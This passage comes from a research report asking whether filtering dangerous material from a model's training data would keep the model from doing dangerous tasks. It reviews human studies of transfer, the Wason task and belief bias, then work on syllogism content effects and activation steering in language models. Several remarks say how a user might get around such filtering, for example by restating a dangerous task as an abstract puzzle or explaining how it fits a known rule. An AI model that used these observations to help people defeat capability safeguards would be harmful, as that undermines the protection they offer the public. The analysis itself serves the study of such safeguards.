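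Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing “Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”*, thought that the cups were a bad example. One third and two thirds make a full cup, as in ordinary addition, but in the system being taught, 1 and 2 make 0. They replaced the full cup with an empty one, so that a third and two thirds leave nothing over. They also gave every version the same cover story, a children's game, because the archaeologist story resembled the original transfer task more than the detergent worker story did. Their 76 Swiss students took all the transfer tests, including one on a new system with five numbers instead of three.

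| Learned with | Tested on | Kaminski and colleagues | De Bock and colleagues | Trninic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Arbitrary objects | 76% | 75% | 78% |
| Cups | Arbitrary objects | 44% | 50% | 73% |
| Symbols | Pizza slices or tennis balls | – | 73% | 90% |
| Cups | Pizza slices or tennis balls | – | 84% | 95% |
| Symbols | Five-number system | – | – | 70% |
| Cups | Five-number system | – | – | 78% |

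With the better cups, the disadvantage on arbitrary objects shrank from about 30 points to five, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trninic and colleagues changed the cups and the stories together, so they cannot tell which change mattered, though they suspect it was the empty cup. They also kept every student in the analysis, whereas the two earlier teams had dropped students who scored below chance on the lesson. This made little difference to their own results.

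The claim that concrete examples block transfer probably does not hold in general. The more useful finding for this report is that people who learned the system from meaningless symbols could apply it to pizza and tennis balls. The 73% and 90% in the third row come from the tests closest to the safety proposal, and Kaminski and colleagues' central experiment had no such test. These scores should be discounted somewhat, because no group took the tests without a lesson, and a bright student might work out a good deal from the examples and from knowing how fractions behave. But nothing in the table suggests that knowledge learned in the abstract fails to transfer to concrete problems.

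A study of younger learners had a similar result. In *Children's acquisition of fraction knowledge from concrete versus generic instantiations*, Kaminski and Sloutsky (2012) taught 64 first-graders to label fractions using either black and white circles or purple and orange flowers, then tested them on pictures of objects such as cars, cupcakes and half-eaten chocolate bars. Both groups did well on the new objects. The children who had learned from circles did better at first, but after two weeks the groups differed little.

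Teachers often combine the two approaches by starting with a concrete example and gradually removing the detail, which is called concreteness fading. McNeil and Fyfe had one group of undergraduates learn the three-element system from cups, then from the Roman numerals I, II and III, and finally from arbitrary symbols. Across tests given immediately, one week later and three weeks later, this group averaged 22.9 out of 24 on new games, while students who had seen only symbols or only concrete examples averaged 20.0. Those other two groups differed by more than four points at first, but by only about one after three weeks. A language model's ordinary training data also combines concrete and abstract material, since it contains both worked cases and textbook statements of the principles behind them, though in no particular order.

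### Teaching people a rule about samples

Everyday judgement is messier than the three-element system, a toy problem for which participants had no competing way of thinking. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) tested whether people taught the law of large numbers would use it to reason about things like slot machines, basketball players and the choice of a college. Under this law, a larger random sample is more likely to resemble the population it comes from.

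Their first experiment had 347 adults and high-school students. One group learned only the rule, by reading four pages about sampling and watching an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. The experimenter drew them one at a time, then in fours, then in twenty-fives, so that people could see the larger samples come closer to the true proportion. A second group read three everyday problems with worked answers, a third did both, and a fourth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example. Everyone then wrote answers to the same problems. A coder who did not know which lesson each person had received judged whether each answer used statistical reasoning and, if it did, whether the reasoning was good.

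| Lesson | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Three worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% |

A lesson with no everyday content helped as much as one made up of everyday examples, and the two together helped more than either alone. The one-sentence definition did almost nothing, even though the experimenters had in effect told those people which principle to use, so telling people which rule to use helps only if they have learned the rule properly.

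The worked examples all concerned measurable things, such as athletic performance, but they helped just as much with lotteries and with personal judgements, such as whether a student would like a college. Fong and colleagues checked this with 166 undergraduates, who learned the rule together with examples from one of three domains: obvious games of chance, measurable events or subjective judgements. Untrained students gave statistical answers 53% of the time, and all three trained groups beat them by 19 to 28 percentage points. No group did particularly better in the domain it had practised.

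Fong and colleagues warn against expecting such complete transfer everywhere. Their domains were very broad, and they tested people straight after the lesson. The trained groups had also read a hint that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. By contrast, Bassok and Holyoak cite work in which purely formal training in logic had little effect until students also saw examples.

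Fong and colleagues therefore tried to remove the hint. They telephoned 193 men who were taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and claimed to be running a survey of opinions about sport. None of the men suspected a connection with the course. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Most people suggest something like complacency. The statistical answer is that a player wins the award after an exceptional year, and exceptional years tend not to repeat. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. It also rose on a question about early-season batting averages, from 50% to 70%, but not on two other questions.

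So studying an abstract subject can change how people think about a concrete one without prompting, though after a term of statistics most of these students still gave the wrong sort of explanation for the rookies. A university course also includes examples, so it doesn't test abstract teaching alone. Truong (2022) found a similar effect with the Linda problem, in which many people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Training with Venn diagrams, which show that the first group lies inside the second, improved people's answers even when Truong hid the purpose of the training. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett report that graduate study in psychology and in medicine had large effects on everyday reasoning.

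### Why brain training does so much less

A large body of research seems to point the other way. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, conclude from meta-analyses that cognitive training has an average far-transfer effect of zero, with little or no real difference between types of training. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, pooled 50 studies of a commercial programme that trains working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information briefly. They found effects close to zero on other cognitive abilities. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist*, found small to moderate benefits for children who learned chess or music, but the benefits were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those that also gave the comparison group an engaging activity.

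These results are compatible with the experiments on algebra and sampling, which tested something different. The programmes in *Cognitive Training* all aim to raise general cognitive ability, and they assume that practice on any suitable task can strengthen a faculty such as memory or reasoning. Fong and colleagues taught people a particular rule and then checked whether they used it in their answers. They did not claim that 25 minutes of training had improved anyone's general ability.

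A rule can transfer to a new case because it is true of that case too. The formula for summing a progression works for rods and for runways, so a student who recognises a progression in either can apply the formula without learning anything more. Someone who practises recalling sequences of flashing squares gets better at that, no doubt partly through tricks that suit flashing squares, but learns nothing that is also true of geometry or reading. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's account of identical elements, provided that a rule can count as an element. It also fits Sala and Gobet's meta-analysis of 393 results. *Working memory training in typically developing children* found that training improved children's performance on other memory tasks in proportion to how closely those tasks resembled the one they had practised.

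The brain-training results are a poor fit for defending (A), although they are the best-known evidence that far transfer is rare. A model that reads a textbook on experimental design is learning rules, and the evidence on rules is much less reassuring. If training on harmless abstract material did work like brain training, the model would be no better at useful tasks either, so the developer would gain nothing from it.

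In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala and colleagues (2019) warn that a significant effect reported by a small study has a good chance of being a false positive. Their warning is about brain training, but it also applies to Bassok and Holyoak's first experiment, which had only six students in each group. Fong and colleagues had several hundred participants and found much the same effects twice, so their results deserve more weight.

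### When a taught rule reaches a concrete problem

These findings come from people, so their implications for (A) are predictions that need to be checked on models. How the learner was taught the rule matters most. Students who learned a procedure as a fact about motion used it only for motion, while students who learned it as algebra used it on almost any kind of problem. If models are similar, replacing the names and substances in a technical text with placeholders might make its methods more likely to transfer, because it would remove the cues that tied them to one subject. (A) would be stronger for techniques that a model has seen only in one harmless field and in that field's terms. It would be weakest for the general methods of planning and troubleshooting that developers most want to keep.

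How the new problem is presented also matters. In Bassok and Holyoak's third experiment, 32 students learned the algebra and then were given the physics problems with different introductions. Those who had just read five pages explaining velocity and acceleration used the algebra on 35% of the problems. Those who had read a general introduction to physics, or only a short paragraph, used it on 59%. Explaining the concepts apparently made them seem essential and the algebra irrelevant. A model given a dangerous task in the vocabulary of its field might likewise miss a pattern that it knows. That would give (A) some support where a model acts unprompted, but a user can get around the problem by restating the task as a plain puzzle. Filtering could even make a model more likely to notice the pattern, since a model that has never studied the field's concepts has less to distract it. Novick and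 Holyoak's finding that expertise helps people adapt a solution suggests the opposite, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

People also have to see how the parts of a problem fit the rule. Fong and colleagues asked students with no statistical training why a diner who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed on returning. Only 5% gave a statistical answer. When the diner had chosen the meal by dropping a pencil on a menu he could not read, 50% did. The cue made people more likely to think of chance, but their statistical answers were no better. (A) should therefore hold up best for tasks where it is unclear how the parts of the problem fit the rule. A knowledgeable user could remove much of that protection by explaining the fit.

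Whether abstract teaching helps also depends on how much the learner already knows. Fong and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that almost nobody solves without training, and they suspect that brief lessons help only with problems that some untrained people can already solve. In *Effects of variation and prior knowledge on abstract concept learning*, less knowledgeable students learned better from similar examples, and more knowledgeable students learned better from varied ones. This suggests that (A) is more plausible when the dangerous task is far beyond the model's existing abilities. This protection would weaken as models improve, so a developer who measured it in one model could not assume that the next would have it.

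Every problem in these experiments also gave students the facts they needed to apply the rule, such as how far the jet travelled in its first and last seconds, how large each sample was or how much of the pizza the cook had burned. None of the studies tested whether someone who knows the rule can find or work out a missing number, and (B) depends on that.

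## How the content of a problem changes human reasoning

People often reason far better about one subject than about another when the logic is identical, which psychologists call a content effect. This happens even though rules of logic should be the easiest to transfer, since they apply to any subject, while the rules in the earlier lessons apply only to certain kinds of problem. For example, if everyone on a ward has a fever and Tom does not, then Tom is not on the ward, and the same inference works for ships and prime numbers. If models are similar, one that reasons well about harmless subjects might still reason badly about dangerous ones, as (A) requires.

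### Four cards and a bar

The best-known demonstration is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

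The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K and the 4 cannot break it, because the rule allows a consonant to have any number. Most people choose E alone or E and 4, and about one in ten gets the answer right.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave the same problem a different subject. Participants imagined they were police officers in a bar, enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. Each card stood for a customer, with the drink on one side and the age on the other.

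| Letters and numbers | Customers in a bar | Turn the card over? |
|---|---|---|
| E (vowel) | Drinking beer | Yes |
| K (consonant) | Drinking a soft drink | No |
| 4 (even) | Over the legal age | No |
| 7 (odd) | Under the legal age | Yes |

According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% of participants solved this version. In *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, Neilens (2005) found a similar gap among 60 students at Plymouth. Before training, they solved 10% of problems with arbitrary content and just over 60% of problems about permissions.

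Not every realistic subject helps. In 1972, Philip Johnson-Laird and two colleagues found that British participants did well with a rule about the postage on sealed and unsealed envelopes. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts that Griggs and Cox failed to reproduce this result, or an earlier one about travel, with American students. The Americans knew about underage drinking but not the postage rule. Perhaps people just remember what a violation looks like instead of reasoning about the cards. That would strongly favor (A), because a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject would have nothing to remember.

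### Familiar facts or familiar relations

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tested the memory explanation in 1985. Students in Hong Kong, where the post office had used a similar postage rule, did better on the envelope problem than students in Michigan, where it had not. But when the experimenters explained that sealed mail is usually personal and that the post office wants to charge more for it, the Michigan students did about as well as the Hong Kong students. Cheng and Holyoak then tested a rule with no specific subject, "to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P". Students could hardly have been remembering a particular case, but about 60% solved this version, compared with about 20% for a version with ordinary cards.

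Cheng and Holyoak concluded that people use "pragmatic reasoning schemas", sets of rules for common kinds of situation, such as permissions, obligations, and causes and effects. Holyoak and Cheng (1995) describe these schemas as more general than any known case but less general than formal logic, much like the convergence schema in the fortress experiments. *On the natural selection of reasoning theories* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1989) applies the four rules of the permission schema to the bar: someone who drinks must be of age, someone who does not drink need not be, someone of age may drink, and someone under age must not. The first and last rules pick out the same two customers as logic does, so people can reach the logically correct answer without using logic.

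In 1989, Leda Cosmides proposed a narrower explanation, that humans evolved a special ability to catch cheats, who take a benefit without paying its cost. Cosmides invented a tribe in which a man must have a facial tattoo to eat cassava root, and most people solved the problem although the custom was new to them. When Cosmides reversed the rule to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root, most people still looked for untattooed men eating the root, although logic now called for checking the other two cards. Cheng and Holyoak object that a customer of legal age has not paid anything for the right to drink. The theory can cover the drinking rule only by stretching "cost" to mean any requirement, which makes it hard to distinguish from theirs.

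Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that most people do little reasoning about the cards and choose the ones that seem relevant. In the bar version, people think of an underage drinker at once, but nothing in Wason's version draws their attention to a vowel paired with an odd number. Sperber and his colleagues wrote a version about a machine that had been printing the wrong letter on the back of cards numbered 6, and more than half of their participants solved it, although it involved only letters and numbers. In *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance on Wason's Selection Task?*, Noveck and O'Brien (1996) point out that Cheng and Holyoak's abstract permission problem also had much richer wording than the standard task. They found that richer wording helped on its own, so the jump from 20% to 60% probably overstates the effect of the permission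 schema.

These theories have different implications for (A). If Cosmides is right, the improvement is limited to social rules and would be little use to someone working out a technical procedure. If the improvement comes from schemas for permissions or causes, it should extend to any subject with preconditions or causes, which includes nearly all technical work. If it comes from relevance, a user may be able to produce it by rewording the problem. Only the memory explanation requires people to have met the particular subject before, and it does not easily explain the results with tattoos or the abstract permission rule.

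### Teaching the formal rule

People might do better on every version if they learned the logic itself. Cheng, Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tested this in 1986, in the closest study in this literature to a test of whether people can apply a rule learned without content to concrete cases. Neilens describes their materials in detail. One group read a seven-page booklet on the logic of "if … then" statements, with diagrams and exercises. A second group worked through two selection problems with realistic subjects and learned the correct answers. A third did both, with explanations that applied the rule to the problems. Everyone then took a test that included both arbitrary and realistic problems.

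| Training | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Formal rule | 65% |
| Worked examples | 62% |
| Formal rule and worked examples | 39% |

Cheng and colleagues judged that neither the rule nor the examples worked alone. They thought that people who learn only the rule cannot see how it applies to a concrete problem, and that people who see only examples do not grasp the rule behind them. They also tested students at the beginning and end of a university logic course and found no reliable improvement. In the experiments on the law of large numbers, by contrast, the rule alone and the examples alone each helped.

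In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett attributes the difference to what people already know. They have a rough sense that larger samples are more trustworthy, which a lesson in statistics can improve. They have no such sense of the less obvious rules about "if … then" statements, so a lesson in logic has nothing to build on. Nisbett reports that even two years of graduate study in philosophy did not improve this kind of reasoning. Lehman and colleagues found that graduate training in law, medicine and psychology did, although those subjects don't usually teach formal logic. Students in these fields get a lot of practice with obligations or causes, which fits the idea of pragmatic schemas.

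Cheng and colleagues therefore tried teaching a schema directly. Their two-page lesson explained what an obligation is and gave four rules for checking whether someone has broken one. It improved performance on obligation problems compared with both no training and a similar lesson that gave the same checks for contingencies, in which one thing simply implies another. The contingency lesson helped somewhat with arbitrary problems but not with obligation problems. The obligation lesson also seemed to help with two arbitrary problems, but Neilens points out that one of these used the rule that cloth with red threads "must be stamped with a triangle", which sounds like a regulation.

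Neilens saw two other weaknesses in the 1986 experiments. The worked examples that accompanied the formal rule were about a shop and a painting, so the most successful training was not really abstract. Cheng and colleagues also didn't report separate results for arbitrary and realistic problems. Neilens used arbitrary examples instead and scored each kind of problem separately. Each group had 30 students, and the second group learned the obligation schema with two worked obligation problems.

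| Problems | Formal rule: before | Formal rule: after | Obligation schema: before | Obligation schema: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 13% | 39% | 7% | 21% |
| Obligations | 50% | 52% | 48% | 75% |
| Permissions | 60% | 58% | 65% | 80% |

Students who learned the rule through arbitrary content became three times as good at arbitrary problems but no better at realistic ones. This is the best evidence for (A) among the human experiments. The students had room to improve, since they still got more than 40% of the realistic problems wrong. Perhaps a familiar subject prompted them to use the schema they already had, and they never thought of the new rule.

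But the result seems to depend on how people learn the rule. Neilens reports that all the other training in these experiments transferred, including lessons that explained at length the right and wrong answers to arbitrary card problems. In 1989, Paul Klaczynski and colleagues used lessons of this kind and found that students could apply what they learned from arbitrary problems to realistic ones, but not the reverse. This matches the experiments in which algebra students handled physics much more readily than physics students handled algebra. Neilens also found that students who scored higher on an intelligence test gained more from training, so this protection too might weaken as models improve.

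### Believable conclusions

A familiar subject helps people with the selection task, but it can also hinder reasoning, because people tend to accept conclusions they already believe, whether or not they follow. Psychologists call this belief bias. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap, and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. Everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the premises, because both could be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

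In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students arguments like these, written as short news articles. The students had to assume that everything in the article was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, tested whether the articles, the order of the terms or the instructions had caused the bias. The table gives the percentage of conclusions students accepted in each experiment.

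| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Second | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Third | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

A perfect reasoner would score 100, 100, 0 and 0. The effect of logic is the average acceptance of valid conclusions minus the average acceptance of invalid ones. In the first experiment, this was:

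(92 + 46) / 2 − (92 + 8) / 2 = 69 − 50 = 19 points

The effect of belief is the average for believable conclusions minus the average for unbelievable ones:

(92 + 92) / 2 − (46 + 8) / 2 = 92 − 27 = 65 points

The two effects also interact, because belief matters more when the argument is invalid. The interaction is the effect of belief on invalid arguments minus its effect on valid ones:

(92 − 8) − (92 − 46) = 84 − 46 = 38 points

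| Experiment | Effect of logic | Effect of belief | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 65 | 38 |
| Second | 34.5 | 38.5 | 29 |
| Third | 35.5 | 49.5 | 23 |

Belief influenced students more than logic did in all three experiments, although they clearly had some ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The bias remained even when the third experiment stressed that a conclusion must follow necessarily, although the interaction fell just short of statistical significance.

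In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted the first, nine accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, eight accepted the second. Students' judgments of one argument barely predicted their judgments of the other, so the averages do not come from a mixture of logical students and biased ones. This suggests that logic and belief compete within each person.

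In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare two explanations of the interaction between logic and belief. One is that people check the logic only when they disbelieve the conclusion. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and rely on belief when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out.

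Neilens found something like the first pattern in arguments that drew conclusions from small samples. Untrained students used more sophisticated statistical reasoning when they disagreed with the conclusion (scoring 3.0 out of 6) than when they agreed with it (1.9) or had no opinion (1.5). Students trained on the law of large numbers scored between 4.4 and 4.7 on all three kinds of argument. Telling students to set their beliefs aside, without teaching them the rule, did not help. But when trained students only had to mark a scale, they still rated the arguments they agreed with as much stronger. They reliably applied the abstract rule to subjects on which they had strong opinions only when they had to write out their reasons.

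### Does belief change the reasoning or just the answer?

Acceptance rates alone cannot show whether belief makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad. A person might judge how strong an argument seems and say "valid" if it passes some threshold. Belief could make this judgement less accurate, or it could only lower the threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate these two effects.

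Subtracting the share of invalid arguments a person accepts from the share of valid ones can make them look much more logical even when their ability to tell the two apart has not changed. Suppose the apparent strength of invalid arguments follows a bell curve, and that of valid arguments follows the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. With a low threshold for accepting arguments, a person might accept 98% of valid arguments and 84% of invalid ones, a difference of 14 points. With a higher threshold, the same person would accept 50% and 16%, a difference of 34 points.

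Applying this to the second experiment by Evans and colleagues gives a gap between valid and invalid arguments of about 0.7 standard deviations for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, so belief still appears to affect the reasoning. But the calculation assumes that valid arguments vary in strength as much as invalid ones do. If valid arguments vary about twice as much, a change of threshold alone can account for all four acceptance rates. Four percentages are too few to show which assumption is right.

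Karl Christoph Klauer and colleagues argued in 2000 that belief affects the reasoning itself. They proposed that people look for a way a believable conclusion could be true, or a way an unbelievable one could be false. In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit asked participants how confident they were in each answer, which provides many more data points. They found that Klauer's model did not fit and that belief changed only the threshold for calling an argument valid. Klauer replied that the model does fit when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments.

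Later work mostly supports the view that belief changes people's threshold for accepting an argument. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) reached this conclusion in *Belief bias is response bias*, using a more elaborate model of how people decide. But *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes experiments by Dries Trippas and colleagues in which belief also changed accuracy when participants with higher cognitive ability judged complex arguments without a time limit. Those are closer to the conditions in which someone would use a capable model for a difficult task.

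To the extent that belief only shifts the threshold for calling an argument valid, belief bias is poor support for (A). People can still tell good arguments from bad ones, and asking them which of two arguments is stronger would make their general readiness to say "valid" matter much less. This threshold differs from reasoning ability much as willingness differs from harmful competence. If a model gave worse answers about an unfamiliar subject, its developer would need to check whether it reasoned worse or was just more reluctant to commit to an answer.

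### Two readings of content effects

A supporter of (A) could argue from these experiments that skill at formal reasoning is tied to familiar content. People who fail Wason's problem when it uses letters and numbers succeed when it is about drinkers, and studying logic makes people only a little better at everyday problems. A model trained without data on a dangerous subject might then reason about that subject as badly as people reason about Wason's cards, even if it were good at everything else.

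Alternatively, familiar content may improve performance, and ordinary knowledge may provide most of the familiarity people need. The Michigan students had no experience of the postage rule, but one sentence of explanation was enough because they already understood why an organisation might charge more for some things. Similarly, someone who knows the harmless parts of a technical field would apply a good understanding of its causes, preconditions and safety checks to a dangerous problem in that field. Removing the dangerous examples would leave nearly all of that understanding intact.

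The second reading fits the evidence better. If people needed to know the particular subject, they should have failed on the tattoo problem and the abstract permission rule, but most did not. The first reading has some support from Neilens, whose students kept a rule they had learned from arbitrary cards separate from realistic problems. Even so, the second reading does not support the conclusion that (A) needs. If people reason best with moderately general schemas learned from everyday regulations and causes, then a model that learned in the same way would get its most useful schemas from the harmless data that developers want to keep.

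Belief bias complicates this, because knowledge of ordinary cases can also mislead people. In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, students were right 92% of the time when the logically correct answer matched their beliefs, but only 27% of the time when it conflicted with them. (A) may therefore be stronger for dangerous tasks with a step that contradicts what people in the field normally expect. The protection would be weaker if the user could try the step and see the result, since a failed attempt would show them that their assumption was wrong.

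None of these experiments used dangerous content, and their results are hard to extend to it for two reasons. Each problem called for a single inference, whereas a dangerous project may need dozens, so a modest content effect at each step could add up to a large one. The experiments also compared familiar topics with ones that nobody could know, such as an invented tribe or a set of arbitrary cards. The safety proposal creates a case in between, in which the learner knows most of a field but has never seen one part of it. Testing that in people would require teaching them a field with one branch missing, then giving them problems from that branch along with all the facts they needed. This is easier to do with language models, because researchers can choose the training data.

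## How the content of a problem changes language models' reasoning

Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up the human tendency to accept conclusions that sound true. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with three tasks. The simplest was to judge what follows from a single statement. The others were syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like the one about cigarettes) and Wason's card problem. Their preprint used two sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. The 2024 journal version added other models and new human participants.

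Like people, the models were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the logic. They also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer. The models resembled people least on the card problem, where the larger models did much better than people and made different mistakes. Those models are now several generations old, and most later work has used syllogisms.

### How large the effect is in newer models

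For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half have true conclusions and half false. For example, "all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore, some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false. Ten open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families judged whether such arguments were valid, first answering immediately and then after reasoning step by step.

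The content effect is the average amount by which accuracy rises when the plausibility of the conclusion points to the right answer. Answering immediately, Qwen2.5-32B was right about 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 60.9% of valid ones with implausible conclusions. For invalid arguments, it was right about 98.0% with implausible conclusions and 67.5% with plausible ones. Its content effect was therefore:

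[(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] / 2 = 34.8 points

The same calculation gives between 38.5 and 65 points for the students tested by Evans and colleagues, though on different arguments.

| Model | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, step by step | Content effect, immediate answer | Content effect, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 90% | 42 points | 15 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 95% | 35 points | 10 points |
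| Gemma3-27B | 87% | 97% | 18 points | 2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 96% | 22 points | 1 point |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 96% | 6 points | 6 points |

The Qwen3 models were trained to reason at length before answering, but this did not remove the effect of a problem's content when they had to answer at once. When they could reason first, the effect was between zero and six points, even with instructions to keep their thinking short.

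The models' errors differ from people's. Plausibility swayed the students more when an argument was invalid, but it swayed nine of the ten models more when the argument was valid, and the tenth equally in both cases. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but 29% of those with an implausible one. This kind of error would help (A) most, because a model that rejects sound reasoning whenever the result is surprising could get stuck on an unfamiliar task.

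As in the human studies, some of the effect is only a change in how readily a model labels an argument "valid". Under the same bell-curve assumption, and with a perfect score counted as half an error short of perfect, Qwen2.5-32B separates valid from invalid arguments by about 2.9 standard deviations when conclusions are plausible and 2.3 when they are not. Most of its content effect is therefore a shift in its threshold for answering "valid". In Qwen2.5-7B the separation falls from 3.3 to 0.9, so the smaller model gets much worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when conclusions are implausible.

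*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models, including some larger commercial ones, on 160 syllogisms. It compared their accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree with their accuracy on problems where the two conflict. The difference was under two percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, which all solved at least 99% of the problems. It was 32 points for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model with more than three times as many weights as GPT-OSS-20B, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

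Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, was 28 points more accurate on problems where logic and belief agree than on problems where they conflict, but this difference is no evidence of belief bias. The measure counts conclusions about invented things as unbelievable, which makes it sensitive to a general tendency to reject arguments. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agree have invalid arguments, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict, so a model that called every argument invalid would appear to have a bias of 52 points. Qwen3-Next accepted 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. If it did this regardless of what the arguments were about, the difference would be about 30 points.

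Content also had little effect on a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) found in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* that the model judged 98.4% of 191 English syllogisms correctly when it answered directly.

### How models represent validity and truth

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause of the effect inside the models. A model processes text through dozens of layers, and each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations from just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average from just before it answered "invalid":

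validity direction = average for "valid" − average for "invalid"

They then had the models judge whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true, and calculated a plausibility direction in the same way. They grouped the activations by the model's own answers, even when those answers were wrong, to learn what the model treated as valid or true.

To test whether these directions control the answers, the researchers changed the model's activations as it ran, a method called steering. They added the validity direction when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every answer when done in the late layers but had almost no effect in the early layers.

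They measured the overlap between the two directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the two models they studied most closely, the similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the layers where steering worked well. As a control, they found directions for judging whether a request is harmful and whether one term is broader than another. These directions had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

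Steering a model with the plausibility direction could make it call an invalid argument valid, and steering it with the validity direction could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, this kind of steering reversed more than three quarters of the answers when applied at the most effective layer.

The controls do not rule out that some of the overlap comes from a general direction for approving or rejecting whatever the model has read, because "valid" and "true" both express approval, while "harmful" and "broader" do not. The overlap still predicts behaviour across 57 combinations of model and prompt, where an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with a content effect about 5.6 points larger. Reasoning step by step reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the overlap, so it seems to limit the overlap's influence on answers without removing it.

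Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate the two judgements. They subtracted the model's average activations during the plausibility task from its average activations during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 35 points to 7 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they no longer depended much on plausibility. They chose the layer that gave the best results, so the reduction may be smaller on new problems.

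Marco Valentino and colleagues had earlier used a different steering method to reduce content effects. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, Valentino's team compared activations that led to correct answers with activations that led to biased ones, and steered the model towards the former. This method can work without explaining the bias, but it requires examples with known correct answers.

In a 2025 study of syllogisms, Geonhee Kim, Valentino and André Freitas searched for the circuit that draws the conclusion. A circuit is a small set of a model's components that is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. From "all A are B" and "all B are C", a model should conclude that all A are C, so it has to drop B, the term that links the premises. The researchers found a circuit that suppresses the linking term whatever the terms mean. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at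 SemEval-2026 Task 11*, summarise the finding as a content-independent mechanism that is entangled with world knowledge, meaning that other components carrying ordinary knowledge interfere with it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the entanglement comes from the training data. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments with false conclusions. If they are right, training on text with placeholders instead of names might weaken the entanglement, because a model cannot use plausibility to judge a statement about "Person 1" and "Place 2".

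### A competition to remove the effect

In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, included a task on separating formal reasoning from content. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, each labelled as valid or invalid and as plausible or implausible. In the first of four subtasks, entrants judged whether new English syllogisms were valid. The second added irrelevant premises, and entrants had to identify the premises the conclusion needed. The other two repeated these tests in 12 languages, including Swahili and Telugu.

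The organisers combined accuracy and content effect into one score, where ln is the natural logarithm:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

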